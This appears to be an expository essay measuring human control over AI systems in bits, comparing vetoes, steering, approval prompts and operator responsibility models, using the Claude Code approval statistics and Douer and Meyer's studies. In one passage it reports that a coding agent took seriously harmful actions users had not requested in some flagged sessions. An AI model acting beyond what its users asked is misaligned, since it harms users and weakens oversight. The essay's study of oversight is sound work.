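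The same problem affects a council. Suppose events are equally likely to favor a project or count against it, and each member independently wants it with probability 80% in the first case and 20% in the second. Each member still wants the project half the time, but the chance that the other four split evenly falls from 37.5%, when members' preferences are unrelated, to 15%. A distribution of preferences therefore has to specify how members' preferences are correlated, as well as how often each member wants each thing.

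Defenders of the index argue that it should ignore how people usually vote. Dennis Leech, whom Gelman and colleagues quote, justifies counting every combination of votes on the grounds that each voter has a right to choose. Gelman and colleagues answer that a model can treat all voters equally without treating all combinations of votes as equally likely, because it can allow their votes to be correlated. They accept a general rule that ignores passing political patterns, and nobody proposes giving Utah extra electoral votes on the grounds that its result is so predictable. But they object to ignoring a pattern that appears in every voting system they examined. Weber's rule for genes similarly leaves out possibilities that never arise in nature but keeps mutations that haven't happened yet.

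*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment that seems to contradict Gelman and colleagues. The researchers gave participants blocks of votes and let them trade support in supervised online chat rooms, removing other political influences as far as they could. Two standard indices reflected the power that participants gained from their votes, but a simple proportional measure did not. This supports the indices as measures of the power that voting rules alone provide. It is weak evidence about elections, because the experiment deliberately left out the influences that make voters' choices correlated.

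"Equally likely" also depends on how we list the possibilities. *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* raises this objection against studies of voting in the European Union. Suppose the planners of the empty lot replace the single housing plan with nine housing designs, so that the list has sixteen plans, twelve of them buildings. The voting procedure hasn't changed, but if all sixteen are equally likely preferences, free instruction rises from 3 bits to 4. For a lenient council that accepts the clinic whenever it wants any kind of building, the veto falls from 1 bit to 0.81.

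### Does power depend on what people want?

Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, argue that a member's power should not depend on the member's preferences. They compare power with properties such as being soluble or flammable. Salt is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, and on their view a council has the same power to reject a draft whether or not it would ever want to.

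They were responding to attempts to include preferences, such as the strategic power index, which Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011) revisit in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*. This index takes account of the players' preferences and strategies, the available policies and the decision rules. *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* (Napel and Widgrén, 2005) defends the use of preferences but agrees that this index has a problem, because it treats a player's average satisfaction as power. By that standard, if a council always wants a park and the AI system builds one whatever the council wants, the council would be as powerful as one that chooses its own plan.

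Napel and Widgrén argue that the comparison with solubility doesn't rule out measuring degrees of power. Plutonium and the xenon isotope that hospitals use in lung scans are both carcinogenic, but plutonium is far more dangerous. Napel and Widgrén agree with Braham and Holler that power concerns outcomes and not the satisfaction people get from them. But to measure someone's power, we need to know which outcomes that person can choose between, and this depends on what others will do. The library council's options, for example, depend on whether the AI system tries to get as much money as possible or proposes what the council wants.

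The council's own preferences can matter for the same reason, since a system that knows them can fit its offer to them. The formula for votes in bits, which separates a member's chance of being decisive from the entropy of their own vote, works only if nobody adjusts to what the member wants. Napel and Widgrén accept that this assumption is reasonable in a referendum with millions of voters, but it is much less reasonable for a council whose proposer has read all its emails.

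Napel and Widgrén also doubt that we can separate what people cannot do from what they would never want to do. They say Braham and Holler would remove the elevator from the options of someone with a phobia of elevators, but keep it for someone who always takes the stairs for exercise. Since a strong dislike can gradually become a phobia, Napel and Widgrén see no clear place to draw the line. They quote David Hume, who felt safe from an armed enemy because the fear of the law was "as strong a restraint as any of iron". A council that has the legal right to close the library but would never do it is a similar case. Napel and Widgrén would weight each situation by how likely it is, given plausible preferences and sensible behavior, rather than simply count the option or leave it out.

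Napel and Widgrén define a player's power as sensitivity, meaning how much the outcome changes, on average, when that player's behavior changes. To apply this definition, we have to decide whether the other players may respond. In a study of lawmaking in the European Union, Napel and Widgrén let all the players reconsider their strategies after one player's preferences change. They also describe an alternative in which the change comes as a surprise and the other players keep their original strategies.

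Suppose the library council's ideal rises from 30 to 40. If the informed AI system detects the change, it raises its draft from 60 to 80, the council approves it, and spending rises by 20. If the system doesn't detect the change, the draft stays at 60, the council approves it, and spending doesn't change. When we set the council's preference by intervention, we should use the effect of 20, because the intervention leaves the system's ability to read the council in place. The effect of 0 measures the influence of the vote alone, with the draft held fixed.

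Sensitivity can overstate control. If the council set the budget itself, a rise of 10 in its ideal would raise spending by only 10. By sensitivity alone, the council with the veto looks twice as powerful as one that sets its own budget, although it ends up spending far more than it wants. Measuring control in bits avoids this error, because the two councils score the same, but it doesn't show the council's loss either.

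### Ability and exercised influence

These disputes are about whether to measure what people are able to determine or how much influence they exercise. The main reason to measure ability is that procedures outlast the people who use them. A city may adopt a rule for approving AI drafts that later councils with different wishes have to follow. People don't lose control by agreeing, as when all the members of a council come to want a park. Ability is also easier to measure when there are few past decisions, as with most uses of AI systems, because it depends mainly on how the procedure responds to different instructions. Channel capacity, the most bits that a procedure could carry under any distribution, is the extreme version of this approach.

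However, a measure of ability can count options people will never use. Suppose an office lets its staff rewrite any part of the letters an AI drafts, but nobody wants to change more than the greeting. The staff could determine many bits but actually determine very few, and someone who wants to know how much of this year's letters came from the staff needs the lower figure.

The ability figure also doesn't reflect changes in what people want. Suppose a country's councils once wanted each of the eight plans equally often, but after years of briefings from the same AI system, they all want the park. With free instruction, the figure based on actual preferences falls from 3 bits to 0, while the ability figure stays at 3. Manipulative briefings could cause this drop, but good evidence that parks improve health could also cause it. The drop is therefore only a reason to look at the briefings.

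The choice of distribution should therefore depend on the purpose of the measurement. To choose between a veto and free instruction, a city should use the preferences that its councils might plausibly hold while the rule is in force, including how members tend to agree. It can apply the test that Gelman and colleagues use for voting models, keeping the patterns that recur and ignoring those that belong to one council. To find out whether people's influence on outcomes has declined over time, the city should use actual preferences and report the ability figure alongside the result, so that readers can see whether the procedure or the preferences changed.

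Whoever writes the drafts should not also choose which preferences count as plausible. Suppose the company that sells the AI system classifies councils only as "for the clinic" or "for leaving the lot empty". If the two preferences are equally likely, the veto and free instruction each give the council 1 bit, so the company can report that a veto gives as much control as free instruction. This calculation leaves out the council members who wanted a library. A city can avoid this by asking people what they want before showing them a draft.

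## How much the assumed distribution changes the comparison

Steering's advantage over the veto varies greatly with the preferences a city counts, so the city has to decide which ones to count. An unreliable AI system can also make the veto better than steering. A smaller version of the empty-lot example shows both effects.

Suppose the lot has only four possible plans (a clinic, a library, a park or a playground) and a strict council votes on the AI system's draft plan for the clinic. If all four preferences are equally likely, steering by free instruction gives the council 2 bits and the veto gives it 0.81 bits, the same as for the four plausible preferences in the larger example.

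Now suppose that 97% of councils prefer the clinic and 1% prefer each of the other plans. Steering drops to 0.24 bits and the veto to 0.19, so the gap shrinks from 1.19 bits to 0.05. Both procedures separate the councils that want the clinic from those that don't. Steering adds only the choice among the other three plans, and few councils want any of them. If a share p of councils prefers the clinic and the rest are evenly split,

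steering − veto = (1 − p) log₂ 3

The two procedures therefore have almost the same mutual information when an AI system drafts what nearly everyone wants. But the 3% of councils that want something else get an empty lot under the veto and their own plan under steering. Mutual information averages over preferences, so a rare preference has little effect on the total, however badly the procedure serves it.

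### When the system misreads instructions

Suppose the AI system carries out an instruction correctly only half the time, and otherwise builds one of the other three plans, each with equal chance. The veto avoids these errors if the system can tell a yes from a no and build its own draft.

Even if we know which plan the council named, we are now unsure what the system will build. The named plan has a probability of ½ and each of the others ⅙, so the remaining uncertainty is

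H(E|P) = ½ log₂ 2 + ½ log₂ 6 = 1.79 bits

With equal preferences, the outcome has 2 bits of entropy, so steering is worth only 0.21 bits. The veto is still worth 0.81 bits, nearly four times as much.

If nobody prefers the clinic and the other three plans are equally likely, the order reverses. Every council rejects the draft, so the veto is worth 0 bits. Unreliable steering is worth 0.18 bits, because naming a plan still makes that plan more likely.

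| Preferences | Steering, always correct | Steering, correct half the time | Veto on the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four plans equally likely | 2.00 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| 97% clinic, 1% each of the others | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Nobody wants the clinic, the others equally likely | 1.58 | 0.18 | 0 |

The veto does worse than unreliable steering only if very few councils want the clinic, which is what the system drafted. If the other councils are evenly split, the two procedures do equally well when about 2.8% of councils prefer the clinic. An even split is the best case for unreliable steering, so the veto does better at any higher share short of 100%, however the other councils divide.

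How reliable steering must be to overtake the veto depends on the number of plans. With four equally likely plans, the system must get about 76% of instructions right. With eight, 48% is enough, because a strict council's veto on one draft out of eight is worth only 0.54 bits.

### Rankings that hold for every distribution

In information theory, a channel is a rule that gives the probability of each output for each input. Each procedure here is a channel from the council's preference to what ends up on the lot, and the distribution of preferences is a separate choice. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014) gives a reason to compare channels without choosing a distribution. Researchers may use the same measuring device in many experiments, and the probabilities of what it measures differ between experiments.

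In *Comparison of Channels*, Makur and Polyanskiy (2016) describe an order that János Körner and Katalin Marton introduced. One channel is "more capable" than another if it has at least as much mutual information under every distribution of inputs. If steering is more capable than a veto, assuming a different distribution of preferences can't reverse the ranking.

We can't check every distribution one by one, but we can check whether one channel is a degraded copy of the other. It is if we can reproduce it by applying a further, possibly random, step to the other channel's output, without looking at the input again. By the data-processing inequality, that step can't add information about the input, so the original channel is more capable than the copy.

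If steering always works, we can reproduce the veto from it by keeping the plan the council named when that plan is the clinic and replacing any other plan with an empty lot. Steering is therefore worth at least as many bits as the veto, whatever councils want. The two are equal when all the councils that don't want the clinic want the same alternative, such as the library.

The shortcut also shows when a longer menu is sure to be better than a veto. In the example with eight plans, the menu offers a clinic, school, park and playground. If the council accepts near substitutes, its pick shows whether it wanted a building or open ground. The lenient council's veto on the clinic can show no more than that, so the menu is more capable. But if the council refuses everything except its favorite plan, it leaves the lot empty whether it wants the library or the garden. If those are the only two preferences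 and they are equally likely, the strict council with the menu has 0 bits and the lenient council with the veto has 1.

In 1953 the statistician David Blackwell related degradation to how useful a channel is for making decisions. For example, a transport planner who sees only what the city built might have to choose a bus route to suit what the council wanted. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains that one channel is at least as useful as another for every such decision, under every distribution, exactly when the other is a degraded copy of it.

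The shortcut doesn't work in reverse, because a channel can be more capable than another that is not a degraded copy of it. Suppose councils want either a clinic or a park. One AI system builds the wrong one 10% of the time. A second never builds the wrong one, but builds nothing 40% of the time. A result in *A Quantitative Version of More Capable Channel Comparison* (Kougang-Yombi and Hązła, 2024) implies that the second system is more capable, because its 40% failure rate is below 0.47, the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. If councils are equally likely to want either, the outcome carries 0.60 bits of information about a council's preference with the second system and 0.53 with the first.

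But a planner who had to guess what the council wanted would do better with the system that errs, because the guess would be right 90% of the time. With the system that stalls, the planner would have to toss a coin whenever the lot was empty, and would be right 80% of the time. The councils would also do better with the system that errs, since 90% of them would get their plan instead of 60%. So a procedure with more bits under every distribution is not necessarily better for every purpose.

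Being more capable also doesn't guarantee that a channel passes on more information from the people the council represents. Makur and Polyanskiy describe a stricter order, "less noisy", in which one channel carries at least as much information as another about anything that influences the input, such as what voters want. A degraded copy is always noisier than the original in this sense, and a less noisy channel is always more capable. The system that stalls is more capable than the one that errs, but it isn't less noisy. Suppose voters are equally likely to prefer the clinic or the park, and the council shares their preference 60% of the time. The outcome then carries 0.017 bits about the voters' preference if the system stalls and 0.019 if it errs.

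Improving one part of a procedure can reduce the council's influence, so we can't rank procedures by ranking their parts. Makur and Polyanskiy prove this with a small logic circuit, which we can turn into a planning rule. Suppose the city builds the clinic only if neither the council nor a standing rule forbids it, and the rule always does. If the system enforces the rule perfectly, the lot always stays empty and the council's vote settles 0 bits. If enforcement fails one time in ten, a coin-flip vote settles 0.05 bits.

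### How badly a ranking can fail

Most pairs of procedures have no ranking that holds for every distribution, but we can still say how much the choice of distribution could matter. Kougang-Yombi and Hązła measure the largest number of bits by which one channel can fall short of another across all distributions. This maximum is 0 if the first channel is more capable.

In the city with four plans, unreliable steering can fall short of the veto by up to 0.87 bits. This happens when half the councils want the clinic and half want one particular alternative, such as the library. The veto then has 1 bit and unreliable steering has 0.13. The veto can fall short of unreliable steering by at most 0.18 bits, which happens when nobody wants the clinic and the other three plans are equally popular.

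When an AI system gets 99% of instructions right, steering still isn't guaranteed to beat the veto, but it trails by at most 0.04 bits. This bound is more useful to the city than "no ranking holds" because it shows that steering loses almost nothing even under the preferences that suit the veto best.

The limit also extends to several decisions. Kougang-Yombi and Hązła prove that the total shortfall of independent channels used in parallel is at most the sum of their individual shortfalls, even when the inputs are correlated. If the city has ten such lots, each with its own draft, the total shortfall is at most 0.4 bits, even if a council that wants a clinic on one lot tends to want clinics on the others.

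### The most a procedure can carry

A city may want a single figure for each procedure that doesn't depend on a distribution someone else chose. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that the channel reaches under any distribution of inputs:

C = max I(P;E), over all distributions of P

The veto on the clinic has a capacity of 1 bit, which it reaches when half the councils prefer the clinic. The other half's preferences can divide in any way, because those councils all leave the lot empty. Steering has a capacity of 2 bits if it always works and 0.21 bits if it works half the time.

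Both steering figures match those for equal preferences because the system treats every plan alike. Hoel (2016) notes in *When the map is better than the territory* that equal probabilities reach capacity whenever a channel is symmetric, meaning that the rows of its probability table are reorderings of one another, and so are the columns. The veto isn't symmetric, since one preference leads to the clinic and three lead to the empty lot, so equal preferences understate its capacity.

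### Three ways to say no

Splitting the housing plan into nine designs changed the figures for equal preferences, and splitting the council's answers has the same effect. Suppose a form lets the council answer "approve" or "reject". If the two are equally likely, the answer settles 1 bit. Now suppose the city redesigns the form so that a council that rejects the plan must tick one of three reasons (too expensive, wrong site or wrong purpose). The lot stays empty whichever reason the council ticks. But if the four possible answers are equally likely, the probability of approval is ¼, and the figure drops to 0.81 bits.

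The council has the same power with either form. A form with seven reasons to reject would give 0.54 bits, and one with a hundred would give 0.08. The designer could restore the full bit by offering as many kinds of approval as rejection.

Hoel uses a similar system with four states. Three of them each lead to any of those three with equal probability, and the fourth always leads to itself. Setting the four states with equal probability gives 0.81 bits. Grouping the first three into one state and setting the two resulting states with equal probability gives 1 bit. Hoel concludes that a coarser description can be a more informative model of a system's causes, and compares the grouping to a code that uses more of a channel's capacity.

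Capacity avoids the problem because it depends only on the total probability of answers that have the same effect. If three answers have the same effect, we can move all their probability to one of them without changing the mutual information. Splitting "reject" into three reasons, or a hundred, therefore leaves the capacity at 1 bit.

Equal probabilities are nonetheless a common default. In *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) group the settings of a cause while trying to keep its control over an effect. Their method needs a probability for each detailed setting, and in practice they make these equal. In an earlier paper on causal control, Simoes and colleagues based the probabilities on the interventions that someone intends to perform. That works for a shop deciding how often to advertise, but not for a council's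 preferences, which nobody intends to set.

### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

We can find the capacity of a veto by hand, but not that of a system that errs differently on each instruction. The standard method for larger channels goes back to Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut, who introduced it in the 1970s, as *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm* (2024) recounts. Pinto and Ribeiro (2026), in *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel*, set out the steps, which for human control are:

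1. Choose a starting distribution that gives every preference some probability. Equal probabilities are the usual choice. A preference that starts at zero would stay there.
2. Work out how likely each outcome is overall. Call this r(e).
3. Give each preference x a score, s(x) = Σ P(e|x) log₂ [P(e|x) / r(e)], where the sum runs over the outcomes. The score measures, in bits, how far the outcomes under that preference differ from the overall mix.
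4. Multiply the probability of each preference by 2 to the power of its score, then divide by the total so that the probabilities again add up to 1.
5. Find the preference whose probability grew by the largest factor. If the base-2 logarithm of that factor is below a chosen tolerance, stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

The algorithm shifts probability toward preferences whose outcomes stand out. On the form with three reasons to reject, each of the four answers starts with a probability of ¼, so the clinic has a probability of ¼ and the empty lot ¾. "Approve" scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and each kind of "reject" scores log₂ (4/3) = 0.415 bits. Step 4 multiplies the probability of "approve" by 4 and that of each rejection by 4/3, which gives 1, ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓. After dividing by the total of 2, "approve" has a probability of ½ and each rejection ⅙. The clinic and the empty lot are now equally likely,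 the mutual information is 1 bit, and another round would not change either result.

Channels with errors take longer. Suppose that, after the council approves the clinic, the system manages to build it only half the time and otherwise leaves the lot empty. A rejection always leaves the lot empty. Starting from equally likely answers, the algorithm gives:

| Rounds completed | Probability of "approve" | Bits |
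|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 |

The best distribution makes approval less common than rejection, because the system always carries out a rejection. At the limit, both answers score 0.322 bits, which is the capacity. *Parameter Estimation of Mutual Information Maximized Channels* (2026) explains that a distribution the update no longer changes satisfies the conditions for the maximum, so this is the right place to stop.

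No round lowers the mutual information, and the stopping rule guarantees a result within the chosen tolerance of capacity. Pinto and Ribeiro cite Arimoto's proof that the number of rounds needed grows at most in proportion to 1 divided by the tolerance, so a tolerance ten times as strict takes at most about ten times as many rounds.

The size of the table of probabilities is a bigger obstacle than the number of rounds. Pinto and Ribeiro studied a channel that randomly deletes bits from a message. They handled messages of up to 31 bits, or about two billion possible inputs, by recomputing probabilities from smaller tables and running many calculations in parallel on graphics processors. The ten-line budget has only 20 bits, or about a million possible inputs. A city would have more trouble filling in the table than computing with it, because the algorithm needs to know how often each instruction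 leads to each outcome. No city could test every possible budget many times, so it would have to assume, for example, that the system misreads each line independently of the others.

### Preferences that nobody would hold

The distribution that reaches capacity may be unrealistic. A strict council's veto on the ten-line budget has a capacity of 1 bit, the same as for the clinic. But it reaches 1 bit only if half of all councils want exactly the drafted budget, out of more than a million possible budgets. If one council in a hundred wanted it, the veto would carry 0.08 bits.

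The assumed distribution also changes with the draft. If the AI system drafts the clinic, the veto's capacity is calculated as if half the councils want a clinic, and if it drafts the park, as if half want a park. Janzing (2021), in *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason*, describes a similar paradox in a method that chooses the most uncertain distribution consistent with what we know. Adding information about how a cause affects its effect can change the probabilities that the method gives to the cause itself, although nothing has happened to the cause. Anyone who reads capacity as a typical amount of control is assuming that half the councils want whatever the system drafts, even though capacity isn't a forecast of what they want.

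The objection is more serious when an AI system serves some people much better than others. One of Hoel's examples has eight states, two of which always lead to themselves while the other six lead to a random state. In the empty lot example, this would be a system that builds the clinic or the library whenever the council asks for it, but builds one of the eight plans at random in response to any other request. If the council is equally likely to request each of the eight plans, it has 0.63 bits. Hoel shows that this rises to 1 bit if the council requests only the clinic or the library, with equal probability.

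The capacity is higher still, at 1.25 bits, for a distribution in which 39% of councils want the clinic, 39% want the library and 21% want one of the other six plans. In a city where every council wants a school, housing or some kind of open ground, the preferences would settle 0 bits. Capacity gives the most weight to the people whose requests the system already handles well, so it can be high even if the system ignores everyone else.

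Hoel considers a related objection, that the experimenter imposes a distribution that doesn't belong to the system. Hoel replies that nature may also act on a system with regular probabilities, some of which may match the ones that make the best model. That could be true of a brain circuit that constantly receives the same kinds of signal. For a council, we can check by asking people what they want. If their answers look nothing like the preferences that reach capacity, the capacity figure describes only what the procedure could do.

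A compromise is to look for the maximum only among plausible distributions. Hoel's "causal capacity" is already restricted in this way. It is a maximum over only the distributions that result from reasonable ways of modeling the system, so it can't exceed channel capacity. For the city with four plans, suppose that no plan is ever the favorite of more than 40% of councils. The veto can then be worth at most 0.97 bits, while steering that always works can still be worth 2. For the ten-line budget, assuming that at most one council in a hundred wants exactly the drafted budget lowers the veto's maximum from 1 bit to 0.08. These limits are debatable, but readers can see them and propose others.

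### Reporting the figures

A city that compares procedures should report the capacity of each, the value under actual preferences, and the range across a few distributions that it states in full. Suppose a survey of councils finds that 40% want the clinic, 30% the library, 20% the park and 10% the playground. Adding this distribution to the three tested earlier gives:

| Procedure | Capacity | Preferences that reach capacity | Bits under actual preferences | Range across the four distributions |
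|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, always correct | 2.00 | All four plans equally likely | 1.85 | 0.24 to 2.00 |
| Steering, correct half the time | 0.21 | All four plans equally likely | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.21 |
| Veto on the clinic | 1.00 | Half want the clinic | 0.97 | 0 to 0.97 |

Readers can use the column of preferences that reach capacity to judge whether anyone would hold them. For the veto, these preferences are close to the survey's, where 40% of councils want the clinic, so the capacity is a fair guide in this city, though it would be a poor one in a city where nobody wanted the clinic.

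The city has to state the distributions because a range over every possible distribution would always start at 0, the figure for a city where all councils want the same thing. Someone could make a procedure look weak by adding such a case, or make it look strong by leaving out the preferences that it serves badly. The stated distributions should therefore include at least one in which few people want what the AI system is likely to draft.

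The ranking can be certain even when the ranges overlap. The ranges for the veto and for steering that always works overlap between 0.24 and 0.97, but steering is ahead under all four distributions, and by the degradation argument it can never fall behind. For the veto and unreliable steering, the city should report the largest shortfall in each direction, 0.87 bits and 0.18 bits. Comparing only their capacities, 1 bit for the veto and 0.21 for unreliable steering, would suggest that the veto is always ahead.

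The city should recalculate the figures whenever the AI system changes. If a new version misread one instruction in ten instead of one in two, the capacity of steering would rise from 0.21 bits to 1.37, and steering would move ahead of the veto under the surveyed preferences.

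## What has been measured when people approve or direct AI systems

Nobody seems to have set people's preferences at random and then counted how many bits of them reach an AI system's actions. But companies and laboratories have published figures that put limits on that number. Some of the best come from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, the agent asks the user to approve individual actions, and users approve 97% of these permission prompts. But they reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

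An answer can't carry more bits than its entropy:

Permission prompt: −0.03 log₂ 0.03 − 0.97 log₂ 0.97 = 0.19 bits

Plan: −0.39 log₂ 0.39 − 0.61 log₂ 0.61 = 0.96 bits

A yes-or-no answer to a plan can therefore carry up to 0.96 bits of control, about five times as much as an answer to a permission prompt and close to the one-bit limit on any yes-or-no vote. However, users answer many more prompts than plans. Anthropic says developers may face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, and a hundred answers could carry up to 19 bits in total. Anything a user types after rejecting a plan counts as steering and adds to the 0.96 bits.

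These figures are upper bounds because nobody varied what the users wanted. The 3% of prompts that users refused might all have been refused by accident, or they might all have been broken commands that any user would refuse. The entropy would be 0.19 bits in both cases, even though differences in users' preferences would have had no effect. The real limit is also lower than the pooled figure if users refuse at different rates. If half of them refused nothing and the other half refused 6% of prompts, the overall rate would still be 3%, but the average entropy would be 0.16 bits.

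The high approval rate does not show why people approve. Anthropic thinks that most permission prompts are for safe, routine commands, but also that many users approve them by reflex. The rate would also be high if the agent avoided proposing actions its user would refuse, as Congress sometimes avoids passing bills the president would veto.

Many users have also given up part of the veto. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. About 62% had clicked "don't ask again" for such commands or used a mode that skips the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. When a command runs without a prompt, the user gives no answer, so the answer's entropy is 0. Any control the user has over that command comes from the earlier decision to stop being asked.

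### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic ran an experiment on whether people notice what they approve. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not have run anything dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

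The experimenters changed only the proposed command, so we can estimate how much a person's answer depends on what the prompt shows. Suppose the prompt is equally likely to show a dangerous command or an ordinary one, and people reject 3% of the ordinary ones, as real users do. At a 13.6% rejection rate for dangerous commands, the answer carries 0.03 bits of information about which kind of command it was. This falls from 0.04 bits at the early rate to 0.002 bits at the late one. The answers of a reviewer who rejected every dangerous command and approved every ordinary one would carry 1 bit. When approval hardly depends on the command, we learn almost nothing from it about whether the user wanted that command.

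Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it published the figures to explain why it was making an automated check the default instead of manual approval. It reports that the check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose than a developer working on a real project, which may have made them careless, though knowing that someone was watching may have made them more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% is suggestive but not conclusive, because each tester saw only one planted command. The two rates therefore come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

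Anthropic had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged for review. In 6.3% of those with manual approval, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Because the sample contains only suspicious sessions, the rate is a poor estimate for ordinary use. But it shows that users can approve actions by hand and still get an outcome they did not explicitly request.

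### The share that automation doesn't explain

Anthropic counted answers. Two engineers at Tel Aviv University, Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, start from the other end and ask how much of the final action the machine leaves unexplained. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human share of responsibility as

human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

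Z is the action that the person and the machine end up taking, and Y is everything the machine observed, concluded and recommended. The share is H(Z|Y)/H(Z), which is 0 if Y fully determines Z and 1 if Z doesn't depend on Y. Because H(Z|Y) = H(Z) − I(Y;Z), the share is the fraction of the variation in actions that Y doesn't account for. Douer and Meyer attribute all of this fraction to the person.

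In the example of the city's empty lot, the ratio can rank procedures differently from a count of bits. Suppose the AI system drafts one of the eight plans at random. The strict council settles 0.54 bits for a known draft, and the lenient council settles 1 bit. But the strict council usually leaves the lot empty, so its outcome has 0.92 bits of entropy, while the lenient council's has 2.5. The human share is therefore 0.54/0.92, or 59%, for the strict council and 1/2.5, or 40%, for the lenient one. If the AI system already knows the council's favorite plan and drafts it, the council's preference still settles 3 bits through the draft, but the human share is 0 because the ratio counts only what people add after the AI system has finished.

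Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon system that detects objects and classifies each as a target or as "noise", meaning something that resembles a target. An operator sees the classification, looks at separate evidence and decides whether to engage. Both the operator and the system make mistakes, and the model uses a number called sensitivity for how well each can tell targets from noise. Sensitivity is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average target and the average noise object on the scale being observed. At 0, targets and noise are indistinguishable.

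The model assumes a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the system is. The operator needs less evidence to engage when the system reports a target, and more when it reports noise. The better the system, the more its report determines the operator's decision. In the worked example, one object in five is a target, and the operator and the system agree on how bad each kind of mistake is. The human share falls below 20% once the system is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to 0 at three times the sensitivity. When the two are equally good, the share is between 40% and 60% if both are accurate and between 60% and 80% if both are poor, because a poor system's reports give the operator little information.

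The human share rises when the operator and the system have different priorities. Suppose the system is three times as sensitive as the operator, but the two weigh mistakes so differently that one requires more than ten times as strong a balance of evidence as the other before it calls something a target. The human share is then between 40% and 50%, compared with under 10% when their priorities match. The operator has good reason to distrust an accurate system that has been set up to serve other priorities.

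The model also supports the earlier point that gates and switches are separate from veto and steering. Douer and Meyer find the same human share whether the operator must authorize each engagement or can only abort it, if we ignore time pressure.

In every version of this example, the operator has the final word. If the operator answered by flipping a coin, those answers would fully determine whether the weapon fires. The human share is low only because a rational operator seldom has a reason to disagree. It measures how much influence the operator exercises, so it can be low even when the operator has complete power to refuse.

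### Inspectors and cheese makers

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, ran two laboratory experiments to test whether people behave as the model predicts. In the first, 60 students acted as quality inspectors. Each item was a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. A red or green light showed how an automated system had classified the item. Students earned a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one. Half of the students had an easy task, with little overlap in lengths, and the others had a hard one, with more overlap. Every student judged 100 items with a weak system and 100 with a strong one, and the first 50 of each 100 were mainly practice.

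| Student | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The model predicts the results well except for weak students with a strong system, whose share was nearly four times what it predicts for a rational inspector. These students overestimated their own ability. Their combined sensitivity with the system was 2.0, while the system's alone was 2.3, so they would have done better by following the light and ignoring the rectangles.

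The second experiment gave 30 students the hard task and two strong systems, one of which had a setting that missed almost no defects but flagged 65% of good items. For that system, the model predicts that the human share rises from 12% to 73%, because inspectors who care more about false alarms should follow the light less. Across both experiments, the predictions correlated strongly with the measured shares. The systematic exception was again that people who were weak at the task relied too little on a strong system.

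Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel. A sensor in each of 30 milk containers signals when the container is empty, and the operator then presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and signals "empty" while milk is still inside. Alerts are therefore correct 99.975% of the time, whereas operators estimated that they could judge a container's state correctly about 90% of the time.

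Flushing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, while climbing up to check an empty one costs 750 shekels in lost production. Even an operator who thinks there is milk in the container should expect an alert that it is empty to be right 99.8% of the time. The expected cost is then about 11 shekels for flushing and 748 for checking, so the best policy is always to follow the alert. Under that policy the alert determines the action, and the human share is 0.

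Five people at the factory read a scenario in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 liters of milk. The factory's control-room operator thought the scenario's operator had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the scenario's operator fully responsible, and the chief financial officer, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar answers. With only one person for each job, this is an anecdote, but it illustrates how someone with a nominal power to refuse can be blamed for not using it, even when a reasonable person never would have.

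The figure of 0 depends on the price of milk. If a ruined container cost more than about 330,000 shekels, an operator who is in doubt should go and look. The operator's judgment would then affect what happens, even with the same sensor, button and ladder. A factory that wanted to know whether its operators could prevent an expensive mistake would need to know how the outcomes vary with that cost, just as a city needs to state which preferences it has counted.

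### Mistakes that count as control

H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know the machine's output, and some of it can come from human error. Two inspectors might each work with a light that is red for half of the items. One always wants to follow the light but presses the wrong button one time in ten. The other deliberately overrides it one time in ten, because they see a defect it missed or a false alarm. For both inspectors, the action has 1 bit of entropy, and 0.47 bits remain once we know the color of the light, so both have a human share of 47%.

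If we instead measure how much the inspectors' wishes determine which button they press once we know the light, the careless inspector has 0 bits, because this person departs from the light at random, regardless of what they want. The deliberate inspector has 0.47 bits. Mutual information with preferences therefore avoids the problem, but it requires knowing what the inspectors wanted, whereas the human share requires only a record of lights and buttons.

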